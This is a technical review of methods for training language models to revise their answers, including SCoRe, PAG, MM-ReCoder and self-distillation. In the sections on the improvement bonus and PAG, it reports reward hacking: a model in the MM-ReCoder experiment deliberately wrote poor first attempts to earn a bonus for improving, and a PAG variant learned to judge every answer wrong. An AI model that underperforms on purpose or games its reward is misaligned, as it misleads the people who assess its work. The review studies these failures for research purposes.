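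In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated how often real models recover. They had a reference model write programs for each problem in 16 conversations of up to three turns, and measured how many conversations contained at least one correct program. They then trained models to write the next program from partial conversations, rewarding each program separately. On problems where fewer than a quarter of the conversations had succeeded, this training raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy from 2.1% to only 7.9%. On problems where between a quarter and a half had succeeded, accuracy rose from 30.1% to 57.4%. All these problems were equally recoverable in theory, but in practice a single revision may not be enough when the model has misunderstood the problem or the feedback is misleading.

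COBALT suggests that a model can improve by training on a fixed set of mistakes from a closely related model. It collects its conversations once and never updates them, whereas DAgger keeps revisiting the learner's current states. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss from this simplification is at most on the order of T√η, where η limits the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model in any state. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, training raised Qwen3 8B's score after eight turns from 32.3% to 38.5%, even though the conversations came from a fine-tuned version of the model. Starting from the fine-tuned version gave 37.9%.

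Wrong feedback can make revision harmful even when the model starts from a correct program. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, so that no correct program could pass them. All six models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got worse over the turns. The accuracy of a Qwen3 model trained with COBALT fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over eight turns. When its training included conversations with wrong test results, its accuracy instead rose by 2.8 points, to 50.5%. However, this training slightly lowered its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, possibly because the model became too reluctant to act on correct feedback.

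## Why models learn not to revise, and how SCoRe prevents it

Training Llama 3 with RISE on its own attempts raised its first-attempt accuracy by 20 points but barely increased how much it gained from revising. Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern while developing SCoRe and called it behavior collapse. The trained model gives its best answer first and then leaves it essentially unchanged.

Behavior collapse and distribution shift need different remedies. Under distribution shift, a model learns to correct the mistakes in its training data but not the ones it makes itself. Training the model on its own current mistakes removes this mismatch, but it doesn't prevent collapse, because the model can still learn to repeat its first attempts.

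### Fine-tuning on successful revisions

Kumar and colleagues looked for both problems in Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, using 500 test questions from MATH. The model answered each question, was told there might be an error, and answered again. Without further training, its second answers were much less accurate than its first.

They then fine-tuned the model on two kinds of revision data. For STaR, a loop that trains a model on its own successful outputs, they sampled two-turn conversations, kept those that went from a wrong answer to a right one, and ran three rounds. For Pair-SFT, they paired wrong answers with separately sampled right answers to the same problems. They also tried adding examples in which both answers are right, to teach the model to leave right answers alone. The figures are percentages of all 500 problems.

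| Training data | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, plus right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, plus right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

Every conversation in the plain STaR data corrects a wrong answer, so the model can't learn from it when to keep an answer. After training, the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Pair-SFT's gain of 1.8 points comes from correcting 27 answers and making 18 right answers wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Pair-SFT also included examples in which both attempts were right, no answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

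Kumar and colleagues measured how much the models rewrote by dividing the number of edits needed to turn the first response into the second by the combined length of the two. A ratio of zero means a word-for-word copy. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its response, whereas the fine-tuned models made few edits and often none. "Collapse" describes the models trained with right-to-right examples better than it describes the plain STaR model, which still changed many answers, mostly for the worse.

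A separate test revealed distribution shift. At several points during Pair-SFT training, the model revised two sets of first attempts, one written by the original model and one it had just written itself. It got better at fixing the original model's mistakes (only slightly on new problems) but worse at fixing its own. Its first-attempt accuracy had hardly changed, so the decline was probably not due to having fewer mistakes to fix. There was a similar gap in programming, where Pair-SFT raised a model's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but the trained model's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3% when it revised its own programs.

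### Why on-policy data is not enough

Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts should remove the distribution shift, so Kumar and colleagues had the model write both attempts and rewarded only the second. Both attempts improved, since the same weights produce them, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model changed its answer less and less often.

"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" explains that two different policies can earn the same reward on the training problems. Suppose a "reviser" gets 60% of them right at first and 90% after revision, while a "repeater" gets 90% right at once and changes nothing. If only the second attempt counts, both earn 0.9 per problem on average. If both attempts count, the repeater earns 1.8 and the reviser 1.5. A large model can become a repeater partly by memorizing the training problems, which helps little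 on new ones. Skill at revising should carry over to new problems, but neither reward favors it.

This argument shows that optimization may not find the reviser, but not that it will find the repeater. That probably depends on the starting point. Untrained Gemini's accuracy fell 11.2 points when it revised, so it could regain those points on the second attempt just by copying its first answer, without learning to find errors.

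*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same diagnosis for a different task. Its model receives a picture of a chart, writes code to reproduce it, and then revises the code after receiving the resulting chart or an error message. Before reinforcement learning, revising code that already ran lowered the score on average, so the model did better by repeating it. After ordinary reinforcement learning on both turns, the model repeated its code in 46.9% of cases and improved only 3.4% of the charts.

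### The two stages of SCoRe

SCoRe first trains the second attempt while holding the first in place. With x for the problem, y₁ and y₂ for the two attempts, and r₁ and r₂ for their rewards (1 if right, 0 if wrong), Stage I is to

maximize E[ r₂ − β₂ KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)) ].

The KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's output. As long as first attempts stay at about 53% accuracy, a model that repeats them cannot do any better, and any further reward has to come from revision. Stage I therefore makes good revisions reasonably likely before training on both attempts begins. A second, weaker KL penalty applies to both attempts. In the mathematics runs, its weight is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the first-attempt penalty (β₂).

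Stage II lets the first attempt improve too, and adds a bonus for progress:

maximize E[ r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) ], minus the weak KL penalty.

The bonus is α for turning a wrong answer into a right one, −α for the reverse, and zero if correctness does not change. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10.

On the 500 MATH problems, SCoRe's model got 60.0% right at first and 64.4% after revising. Revision fixed 5.8% of all problems, or 14.5% of those it first got wrong. It spoiled 1.4% of all problems, or 2.3% of those it first got right, whereas the untrained model spoiled 30% of its right answers. Training changed the effect of revision from −11.2 to +4.4 points. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. A model that always repeated its first answer would have improved by 11.2 points in the same comparison, so SCoRe's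 achievement is the other 4.4 points.

The programming result is more impressive. Gemini 1.0 Pro, trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, scored 52.4% on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second. It fixed 25 of the 164 solutions and broke 5 that had been correct. Before this training, the model improved only from 53.7% to 56.7%.

Revision also made voting more effective on MATH. A vote over 32 independent responses raised accuracy by 7.4 points, whereas a vote over 16 responses with one revision each raised it by 10.5. Over ten attempts, the model improved only slightly after the second and then leveled off.

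Kumar and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, again on MATH:

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| Training on single attempts only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| STaR instead of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |
| No first attempts from the current model | 60.4 | 60.6 | +0.2 |

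The gain of 4.4 points has a sampling error of about 1.2, so there is only weak evidence that Stage I and the bonus each contribute about two points. The evidence that training on the model's current first attempts matters is stronger, because the gain nearly vanished without them.

### Where SCoRe works less well

Results with Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights, suggest that Stage II can undo some of what Stage I achieves. Kumar and colleagues gave the model three attempts and split Stage I into two parts, one for the second attempt and one for the third. Accuracy on MATH over the three attempts was 16.6%, 18.4% and 23.2% after Stage I, and 23.0%, 24.0% and 24.0% after Stage II.

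Stage II raised the final accuracy by less than a point and shifted most of the gain to the first attempt. This is close to behavior collapse, even with the bonus, though it helps anyone who reads only the first answer. Collapse is harmful only to the extent that better revision would have raised the final accuracy further, and we can't tell from these figures whether it would have.

Stage I can also fail outright. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, tried it on the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first attempt's divergence from the original model exploded, and the reward fell to zero. They suspect that the model already revised too little before training. When its second program was wrong, it was almost identical to the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the two attempts are nearly the same, a penalty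 that keeps the first close to the original model's output also restrains the second, which works against the reward for improving it. To test this, they first fine-tuned the model to write second attempts that differ from the first. Stage I then ran without trouble, even with a strong penalty.

### Does the bonus reward failing first?

Adding up the rewards in Stage II for the four possible outcomes gives an odd result:

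| First attempt | Second attempt | Total with α = 2 | Total with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | −9 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |

The total reward is (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂, so when α is above 1, a model gets more reward for correcting a wrong answer than for being right twice. A model that could answer correctly both times would therefore benefit from failing the first attempt on purpose if its probability of then fixing the answer were above 2/(1 + α), which is 67% for α = 2 and only 18% for α = 10.

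But SCoRe adjusts the first attempt's tokens according to r₁ alone, not this total, and the second attempt's tokens according to r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁). A wrong first attempt gets no reward, regardless of the second. This removes the direct incentive to fail the first attempt, although training the second can still affect the first because both use the same weights.

Because of the same separation, the bonus has, on average, the same effect as counting the second attempt's correctness 1 + α times. With α = 2, after a wrong first attempt, a right revision earns 3 and a wrong one earns 0. After a right first attempt, they earn 1 and −2. In both cases, a right revision earns 3 points more than a wrong one. Since r₁ is fixed by the time the model writes its second attempt, subtracting αr₁ acts as a baseline and doesn't change the update's average direction. The subtraction may still reduce noise, since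 answers that stay right or stay wrong earn no bonus and most of the signal comes from those that change.

The results show no sign that the model learned to fail its first attempt to earn the bonus. First-attempt accuracy on MATH was 60.0% both with and without the bonus. On HumanEval it was two problems lower than before training, a difference well within chance. Kumar and colleagues also tried passing 80% of the second attempt's reward back to the first, with α = 1, and the model collapsed into repeating its first answer. In that setup, a correct first answer still slightly raises the first attempt's reward. At α = 10 it would greatly lower it, but they do not report that combination.

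Tang and colleagues observed this problem in an experiment where the reward for the whole conversation was the score of the second chart, plus 0.1 if it beat the first. The first chart's own score did not count, so the model lost no reward by drawing it badly, and it learned to write very poor first attempts. Only 64.5% of its first programs ran, compared with 91.8% without the bonus, and the average score of the first chart fell from 81.8 to 66.7. The second chart scored 84.3, about the same as without the bonus (83.9). The model improved 87.5% of its charts on the second attempt, almost entirely because it had made the first ones worse. When Tang and colleagues gave the first chart's score half weight in the reward, the first attempts recovered, but the model went back to repeating itself in 55.6% of cases.

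Cho and colleagues had warned of this danger in 2025. Their method, CoCoS, rewards the two attempts together with γr₁ + (r₂ − r₁), where r is the share of tests a program passes and γ is 0.5. This simplifies to r₂ − 0.5r₁, so failing and then succeeding earns 1, while succeeding twice earns 0.5. CoCoS also trains the first attempt on this total, so the formula can still favor failing first. Cho and colleagues nevertheless report better first attempts, possibly because failing first earns a higher reward on average only if the correction succeeds more than half the time, and before training their model went from wrong to right on just 1.4% of problems.

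### Revising only after a check

*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent collapse by having the model judge its first answer and write a new one only if it finds the first wrong. Training rewards both correct answers and correct verdicts, checked against an answer key. This method needs no separate first stage, because the model decides whether to change its answer before it starts writing a revision.

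The PAG paper compares PAG with its own version of SCoRe, since Google had not released the original code. The table gives the accuracy of the first and final answers on the 500 MATH problems, averaged over 32 runs.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, first / final | Qwen2.5 1.5B, first / final |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 / 26.6 | 53.2 / 52.4 |
| Single attempts | 32.4 / 32.4 | 61.6 / 62.4 |
| Two attempts, no safeguard | 33.3 / 35.4 | 62.1 / 64.0 |
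| SCoRe | 32.0 / 35.2 | 61.9 / 63.9 |
| PAG | 35.1 / 36.7 | 62.2 / 65.2 |

PAG does best here, but beats SCoRe by only 1.3 to 1.5 points. Surprisingly, SCoRe does no better here than training on two attempts without any safeguard. With Qwen2.5 7B, SCoRe has a small advantage over that baseline, averaging 37.4% across four sets of problems compared with 36.9%, while PAG averages 38.3%. In these experiments, the model trained without a safeguard did collapse, in that it soon stopped changing its answers, but this reduced its accuracy only slightly.

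When Jiang and colleagues made the model revise after every verdict, it quickly collapsed as well, which supports their explanation. The reward fails in a new way in another variant, where the judging step also gets credit for the new answer that follows, and the model learns to call every answer wrong. Suppose 60% of first answers are right and rewriting leaves accuracy at 60%. Calling every answer right earns 0.6 per problem and ends the conversation. Calling every answer wrong earns 0.4 for the verdicts and 0.6 for the new answers. The total is 1.0, as much as a perfect judge earns for its verdicts. PAG avoids this by training each step only on its own reward, which is also how SCoRe avoids rewarding deliberate failure.

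### Comparing revisions of the same attempt

Another way to encourage revision is to compare several revisions of the same first attempt. In ordinary two-turn training, each sampled conversation has its own first attempt. A conversation that copies a first chart worth 0.9 then outscores one that improves a chart from 0.5 to 0.7, and training reinforces the copying. These chance differences between first attempts cancel out over enough samples, but in a small batch they can hide the benefit of revising. If all the revisions start from the same chart worth 0.5, one that improves it to 0.7 outscores a copy, which stays at 0.5.

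*MM-ReCoder* begins this way. For each picture, the current model writes one first attempt and eight revisions of it, and training applies only to the revisions. A second stage then trains the model on complete conversations. After the first stage alone, the model repeated its code in 16.8% of cases instead of 46.9%, and it improved 14.4% of the charts while making 8.4% worse. After both stages, it repeated its code in 21.6% of cases and had the best final score of the versions tested, 86.0, up from 83.7 on the first attempt. When the second stage also included a bonus for improvement and credit for the first attempt, repetition rose to 81.1%.

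*Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (Yuan and Xie, 2025) uses a similar comparison in a method called DPSDP. One model, the actor, writes answers, and another, the critic, comments on them. At each point in a conversation, the method samples eight next messages and picks one that leads to a right answer and one that does not. Training then makes the better message more likely relative to the worse one. Both messages follow the same earlier messages, so a difference between first attempts cannot affect the comparison.

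DPSDP comes with a performance guarantee. Let J(π) now stand for the expected number of right answers in a conversation of H messages. If π* is the policy to compare with and π̂ the trained one, then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × H √(C_S C_A ε).

The two factors C measure coverage. C_S is the largest factor by which π* can exceed the starting model in how often it reaches any given point in a conversation. C_A is the largest factor by which any policy under consideration can exceed the starting model in the probability it gives a message. The term ε is the average squared error in learning how much better one message is than another, measured on the starting model's own conversations. With one answer, one comment and one revision, H is 3. If both factors are 10 and ε is 0.0001, then ignoring the constant, the bound is 0.3 right answers out of a possible 2.

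This guarantee does not rule out behavior collapse, because it concerns the number of right answers, and a policy that answers well on the first attempt and then repeats itself can get as many right as any other. The coverage condition also requires the starting model to already produce good revisions with reasonable probability. To meet this condition, Yuan and Xie first fine-tune the model on comments and revisions from a stronger model.

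The method they run also differs from the one in the theorem. It estimates a comment's value from revisions by the starting model, while the theorem requires revisions by the trained model. It scores a first answer only on whether it is correct, which removes any reward for getting the first answer wrong.

With an actor based on Ministral 8B, first-attempt accuracy on MATH was 58.2%. A vote over five successive answers reached 63.2%, compared with 59.2% for a vote over five independent answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were 55.8%, 58.4% and 55.2%. The five successive answers also required four comments from the critic, so they used more computation. The models did slightly worse when given the whole conversation instead of only the latest answer and the comment on it. Yuan and Xie attribute this to distribution shift, since training included only one revision and no longer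 histories.

### Revision inside a single response

The model trained with SCoRe occasionally corrected itself in the middle of a response, as reasoning models routinely do. In one example, the problem asked for the smallest value of an expression. The model's second attempt first concluded that there was none, then found an error in that argument and reached the right answer, 9.

*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains this behavior directly. A response alternates between solving the problem and verifying the solution, and ends when the model judges a solution correct. Training begins with fine-tuning on responses that contain up to four attempts. The failed attempts come from the model itself, and harder problems have more of them. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the verifications and the final solution but not the failed attempts, so it does not learn to produce mistakes.

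The model is then trained with reinforcement learning, using one of two reward schemes. The simpler one gives 1 if the last solution is right and −1 if it is wrong, no matter how many attempts came before. The other rewards each solution and verification separately, which penalizes failed attempts. Ma and colleagues found that separate rewards made the intermediate steps more accurate and might suit weaker models, while the simpler reward gave stronger models more freedom to explore.

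With about 3,100 examples in the fine-tuning stage, the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH. The same model reached 80.2% after training on the same number of long responses from a larger reasoning model. Revision may account for only part of the 30-point rise, because the rise reflects everything the training changed.

The argument about equal rewards also applies within a single response. If only the final answer counts, a model that solves the problem at once gets the same reward as one that corrects itself on the way. Kang and colleagues found that reflections in reasoning models mostly confirm the answer already reached. Collapse would produce this pattern in a single response, but the pattern doesn't prove collapse, because a useful check would also confirm an answer that was already right.

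If the model has already checked its work, a separate turn is most useful when it brings new information. *MM-ReCoder* allows a fairly direct comparison because Tang and colleagues also trained a version of their model to write its code in a single turn. The single-turn version scored 84.3 on the measure that compares chart elements. The version trained to revise scored 83.5 on its first attempt, 84.8 after two turns and 86.5 after four. Each new turn showed the model its own chart or an error message, yet after two turns it was only half a point ahead of the single-turn version. Part of the benefit came from repairing code that did not run. On charts the model could draw in both turns, the second turn improved the score by an average of 0.3 points.

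More informative feedback can make a much larger difference, as diagnostic feedback did for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Even without new information, a second turn can help when answers are easy to check, as in Stav and colleagues' satisfiability problems. None of these experiments gave the same reasoning model an equal number of extra tokens in its first response, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the second turn.

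## The model as its own teacher, with feedback in view

Self-distillation from feedback updates a model's weights so that the model keeps the benefit of feedback, such as an error message or a user's complaint, after the conversation ends. The model first answers a question without feedback. A copy of the model then takes the question and the feedback as input and computes the probability of each token in the original answer. If the feedback makes a token less likely, training lowers the probability that the model assigns it without feedback.

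*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) gives a small example with Qwen3-8B. A user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that returns the range from 1 to n + 1, which in Python includes n. The user then complains, "Don't include n." Although nobody has written a corrected program, the model, with the complaint in its context, lowers the probability of the part of the range that causes the problem and leaves the other probabilities nearly unchanged.

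On-policy distillation scores tokens in the same way, but its teacher is a separate and usually stronger model. Here the teacher is a copy of the model being trained, and its only advantage is the feedback in its context. Best-of-N methods, such as the RISE variant that keeps the best of 16 revisions, have no right answer to train on until one of the samples is right. Training on rewards alone gives every token of a response the same score and provides no signal when all the sampled answers to a question fail. Even then, a copy with access to the feedback can identify the token that caused the error.

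### How credit reaches single tokens

Hübotter and colleagues call their method SDPO, for Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a question x.
2. Each answer y gets feedback f. If the model has solved the question in any of these attempts, f is a correct solution. Otherwise it is whatever the environment returned, such as an error message or a failed test.
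3. The informed copy reads x, f and the answer, and computes its probabilities for the next token at every position. It writes nothing itself, so this step is cheap.
4. Training moves the model toward the informed copy by minimizing

Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) ).

Step 4 changes only the first of the two distributions. If it changed both, training might reduce the loss by making the informed copy ignore the feedback.

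This is the reverse KL, and minimizing it gives each possible token v at position t the score

log π(v | x, f, y_<t) − log π(v | x, y_<t).

If the model gives "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 without the complaint and 0.1 with it, the score for "+ 1" is −2.20. A closing bracket whose probability rises from 0.08 to 0.6 has a score of 2.01. SDPO computes such scores for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so the model also learns what to write instead.

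Hübotter and colleagues make two changes to keep training stable. They replace the reverse KL with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. They also limit how fast the informed copy changes. In their programming experiment, training with a copy that always used the student's latest weights reached a best accuracy of 36.1% and eventually diverged. Training with a copy frozen at the starting weights reached 48.8%, and two kinds of slowly changing copy gave 49.3% and 50.6%.

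### What SDPO achieved

The main baseline is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reward-only training method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. On 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B started at 27.9%. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO needed only a quarter as many attempts to reach GRPO's final score. Both methods trained on the same 131 problems they were scored on, with half of the tests available during training. The result is therefore good evidence that SDPO learns faster from practice on a set of problems, but little evidence of how well it would do on new ones. Hübotter and colleagues also compare these scores with Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5%, but that comparison is uneven because Claude Sonnet 4 had no such practice.

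The trained model reached 39.9% with only the environment's output as feedback, 42.6% with only its own correct solutions, and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the copy's prompt lowered this to 44.5%, apparently because the copy then stuck too closely to that attempt. Averaging the token scores into a single score per response did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback helps even when tokens aren't scored individually.

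SDPO can also run when the only feedback is whether an answer is right or wrong, by showing the copy a successful attempt at the same question. Hübotter and colleagues tested this with two models on four science subjects and on choosing the right software tool. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%. Nearly all of that lead came from chemistry, where SDPO was ahead by 6.4 points with Qwen3-8B and by 23.3 with Olmo3-7B. Over the other eight combinations of model and task, SDPO led by an average of 0.4 points and was behind in three.

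A model has to understand feedback to benefit from SDPO. The method's advantage over GRPO was large for the bigger Qwen3 models and slight for the smaller ones, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that wrong or uninformative feedback also limits the method.

SDPO can also train a model on one hard problem at a time, updating it after every 16 attempts. On nine very hard programming problems, this found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation containing the earlier feedback. Before this training, the informed copy had never solved 78% of the hard problems, even with feedback in its context. Evidently it could give useful corrections to single tokens even when it couldn't write a correct answer. However, the set of problems is small and includes only those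 that at least one of the three methods eventually solved.

### A reference solution as the feedback

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the informed copy a complete reference solution. Their method, OPSD (On-Policy Self-Distillation), then prompts the copy to solve the problem in its own way, and inserts the student's attempt where the copy's answer would go. They expect this to work because explaining a given solution should be easier than finding one. The method still relies partly on an outside teacher, since a stronger model wrote the reference solutions.

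The copy keeps its starting weights throughout, and the student writes only 1,024 tokens per problem. Responses of 4,096 tokens brought no consistent improvement. Zhao and colleagues also cap how much any one token can contribute to the loss. Without the cap, stylistic words such as reasoning connectives dominated the mathematical content, and accuracy eventually collapsed.

The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

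| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best results | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD, after 100 steps | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| OPSD, best results | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

Accuracy fell when the model copied the solutions but rose when the teacher was given them instead. OPSD clearly beats GRPO for the smallest model. For the other two, the order depends on whether one compares the best results or those after 100 steps, so calling it a tie seems fairest. However, OPSD needs much less compute, because GRPO used eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens for each problem.

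Zhao and colleagues also compared divergences on the 2025 AIME problems, where Qwen3-1.7B started at 36.7% accuracy. With the forward KL, accuracy was 43.9% after 50 steps and 41.1% after 100. At the same points, it was 37.5% and 35.0% with the reverse KL, and 36.9% and 39.0% with Jensen-Shannon. These results come from one model on thirty problems, but there is also a theoretical reason to prefer the forward KL.

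### How a better teacher can make the student worse

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) shows that a small step toward a teacher that earns more reward does not always improve the student under the reverse KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence. The counterexample has one question and three possible answers. The last two columns show the result of one step of size η = 0.1, ignoring terms of order η².

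| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after reverse-KL step | Student after forward step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.386 | 0.410 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.552 | 0.515 |
| Expected reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The reverse-KL step follows the rule

π_new(y) = π(y) × [ 1 − η ( log(π(y)/π_T(y)) − KL(π ‖ π_T) ) ],

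where π_T is the teacher. The log-ratios are −1.79 for the excellent answer, 2.20 for the mediocre one and −0.26 for the bad one. Their average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is the KL divergence, 0.77. Answers with a log-ratio below that average gain probability in proportion to what they already have. The mediocre answer loses 0.064, and 0.052 of this goes to the bad answer, because the student already gave the bad answer ten times the probability of the excellent one. A Jensen-Shannon step of the same size also lowers the expected reward, by about a twelfth as much.

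When there are only two possible answers, a teacher that earns more reward than the student must give the better answer a higher probability than the student does. Any step toward that teacher therefore increases the student's expected reward.

The proposed alternative is to minimize the forward cross-entropy, −Σ π_T(y) log π(y), which for a fixed teacher differs from the forward KL only by a constant. The step then becomes

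π_new(y) = π(y) + η ( π_T(y) − π(y) ),

a straight line from the student to the teacher. The expected reward rises by η times the teacher's lead, which here is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

In the counterexample, reverse KL also ends at 0.325 if the student can match the teacher exactly and training continues long enough, so the loss is temporary. It becomes lasting when training stops early, the teacher keeps changing, or the student cannot match the teacher, all of which are common with language models.

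The guarantee for the forward step requires that the teacher get at least as much reward as the student and that the model be able to move its probabilities in the teacher's direction. The step must be small and use the natural gradient, meaning that it adjusts the weights according to their effect on the probabilities. The proof also assumes that the mix of situations stays fixed, but every update to a language model changes which texts it writes.

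### Credit for later consequences

Agrawal and colleagues' second objection also applies to OPSD with the forward KL. SDPO and OPSD correct each token for the disagreement at that position but ignore any later disagreement the token leads to.

In their two-step example, the student starts by choosing a, b or c with equal probability, as the teacher does. After a, the student cannot match the teacher's second choice, but after b or c it matches exactly. If training counts only disagreement at the current position, the first-choice probabilities stay the same, because student and teacher already agree there. Counting later disagreement as well lowers the probability of a to 1/5 and raises the probability of b to 2/5. The reward is 1 for starting with b, so the student's expected reward rises from 1/3 to 2/5.

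This proves that ignoring later disagreement can lower the expected reward, but the outcome depends on where the example places the reward. If starting with *a* earned the reward instead, the same correction would lower the expected reward from 1/3 to 1/5.

DistIL combines the forward cross-entropy with credit for later positions. This has a side effect that the single-step guarantee does not cover. Cross-entropy is positive wherever the teacher is uncertain, even if the student matches it exactly. Suppose the teacher puts all its probability on one next token after A, but splits it equally between two tokens after B. A student identical to the teacher then has a later loss of 0 after A and 0.69 after B, so training pushes it toward A even if B is better.

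A separate theorem allows the mix of situations to change and bounds how far the trained student falls short of a fixed teacher. Over n rounds, the bound shrinks as 1/√n if the teacher is deterministic, but only as n^(−1/4) if it acts at random, so halving it then takes 16 times as many rounds. The bound is also looser when a single wrong step does more harm, when the horizon in tokens is longer, and when the teacher's probability for some token exceeds the student's by a larger factor. That last factor can be very large when the teacher is an informed copy of the student. For example, if the reference solution reveals a number to which the student gives a probability of 0.001, the copy may give it 0.9.

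DistIL beat SDPO by 3.1 points on average across the four science subjects, with both Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. On LiveCodeBench it scored 48.2% to SDPO's 46.7%. A harder test used 738 mathematics problems, chosen largely because Qwen3-4B had failed each of them in all 512 attempts. The model learned nothing from these problems with GRPO. Training on them with other methods raised its average over five other problem sets from 55.8% to 58.5% with DistIL, 57.1% with OPSD and 56.1% with SDPO. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions lowered it to 52.4%.

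These results are stronger evidence for DistIL as a whole than for the argument about divergences. When Agrawal and colleagues kept the forward cross-entropy but removed the credit for later positions, the method did clearly worse on materials science. Much of the gain there came from that credit, which the single-step guarantee does not cover.

### Knowledge the student cannot have

All these methods train a model to act as if it had read something it won't have when it is used. Suppose the student cannot tell which of two answers is right and gives each a probability of 0.5. The informed copy, which has read the reference solution, gives the right one 0.99. The student can memorize the right answers to the training problems, but this doesn't help on new ones. On new problems it can still copy the style of a solver who already knows the answer, with short reasoning and no checking.

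The objection is weaker when the feedback is one of the student's own successful attempts, as in much of SDPO's training, because the student can evidently write such a solution at least sometimes. Hübotter and colleagues also see the shorter reasoning as an advantage. In their example, a model trained with GRPO used 5,549 tokens on a chemistry question, wrote "Wait" 25 times and got the answer wrong. The model trained with SDPO answered correctly in 764 tokens.

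Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that hesitating less can make a model worse at mathematics. They first measured how a solution in the prompt changes what a model writes, using a 7-billion-weight reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 problems it sometimes solved. They counted how often the model used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

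| What the model saw besides the problem | Accuracy | Tokens | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing a full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter responses explain only part of the decline. Per thousand tokens, the words of doubt fell from 14 to about 5.

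They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written without help and, separately, on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the first set and to 20.2% after training on the second.

SDPO did similar damage. With full solutions as feedback, the model's accuracy fell by about 40% on the AIME problems and about 15% on an easier competition, while GRPO raised accuracy slightly on both. Removing the reasoning from the solutions reduced the damage only partly. Asking the informed copy to express more uncertainty helped only slightly.

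Kim and colleagues tested whether the missing hesitation was a cause by running GRPO with a penalty on the ten hesitation words. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This is fairly good evidence that hesitation matters, but words like "check" and "actually" have other uses, so the penalty may have disrupted more than the expression of doubt.

They attribute the conflict with earlier results to the variety of the problems. The chemistry set has only six main types of question, and the LiveCodeBench experiment tested the model on the same problems it had trained on. A model doesn't need to hesitate on familiar problems, but on unfamiliar ones it needs to notice and abandon bad approaches. In support, they trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128, SDPO learned the training problems quickly, with responses up to eight times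 shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On new problems, the models trained with SDPO did worse than the model before training, especially when the training set was small.

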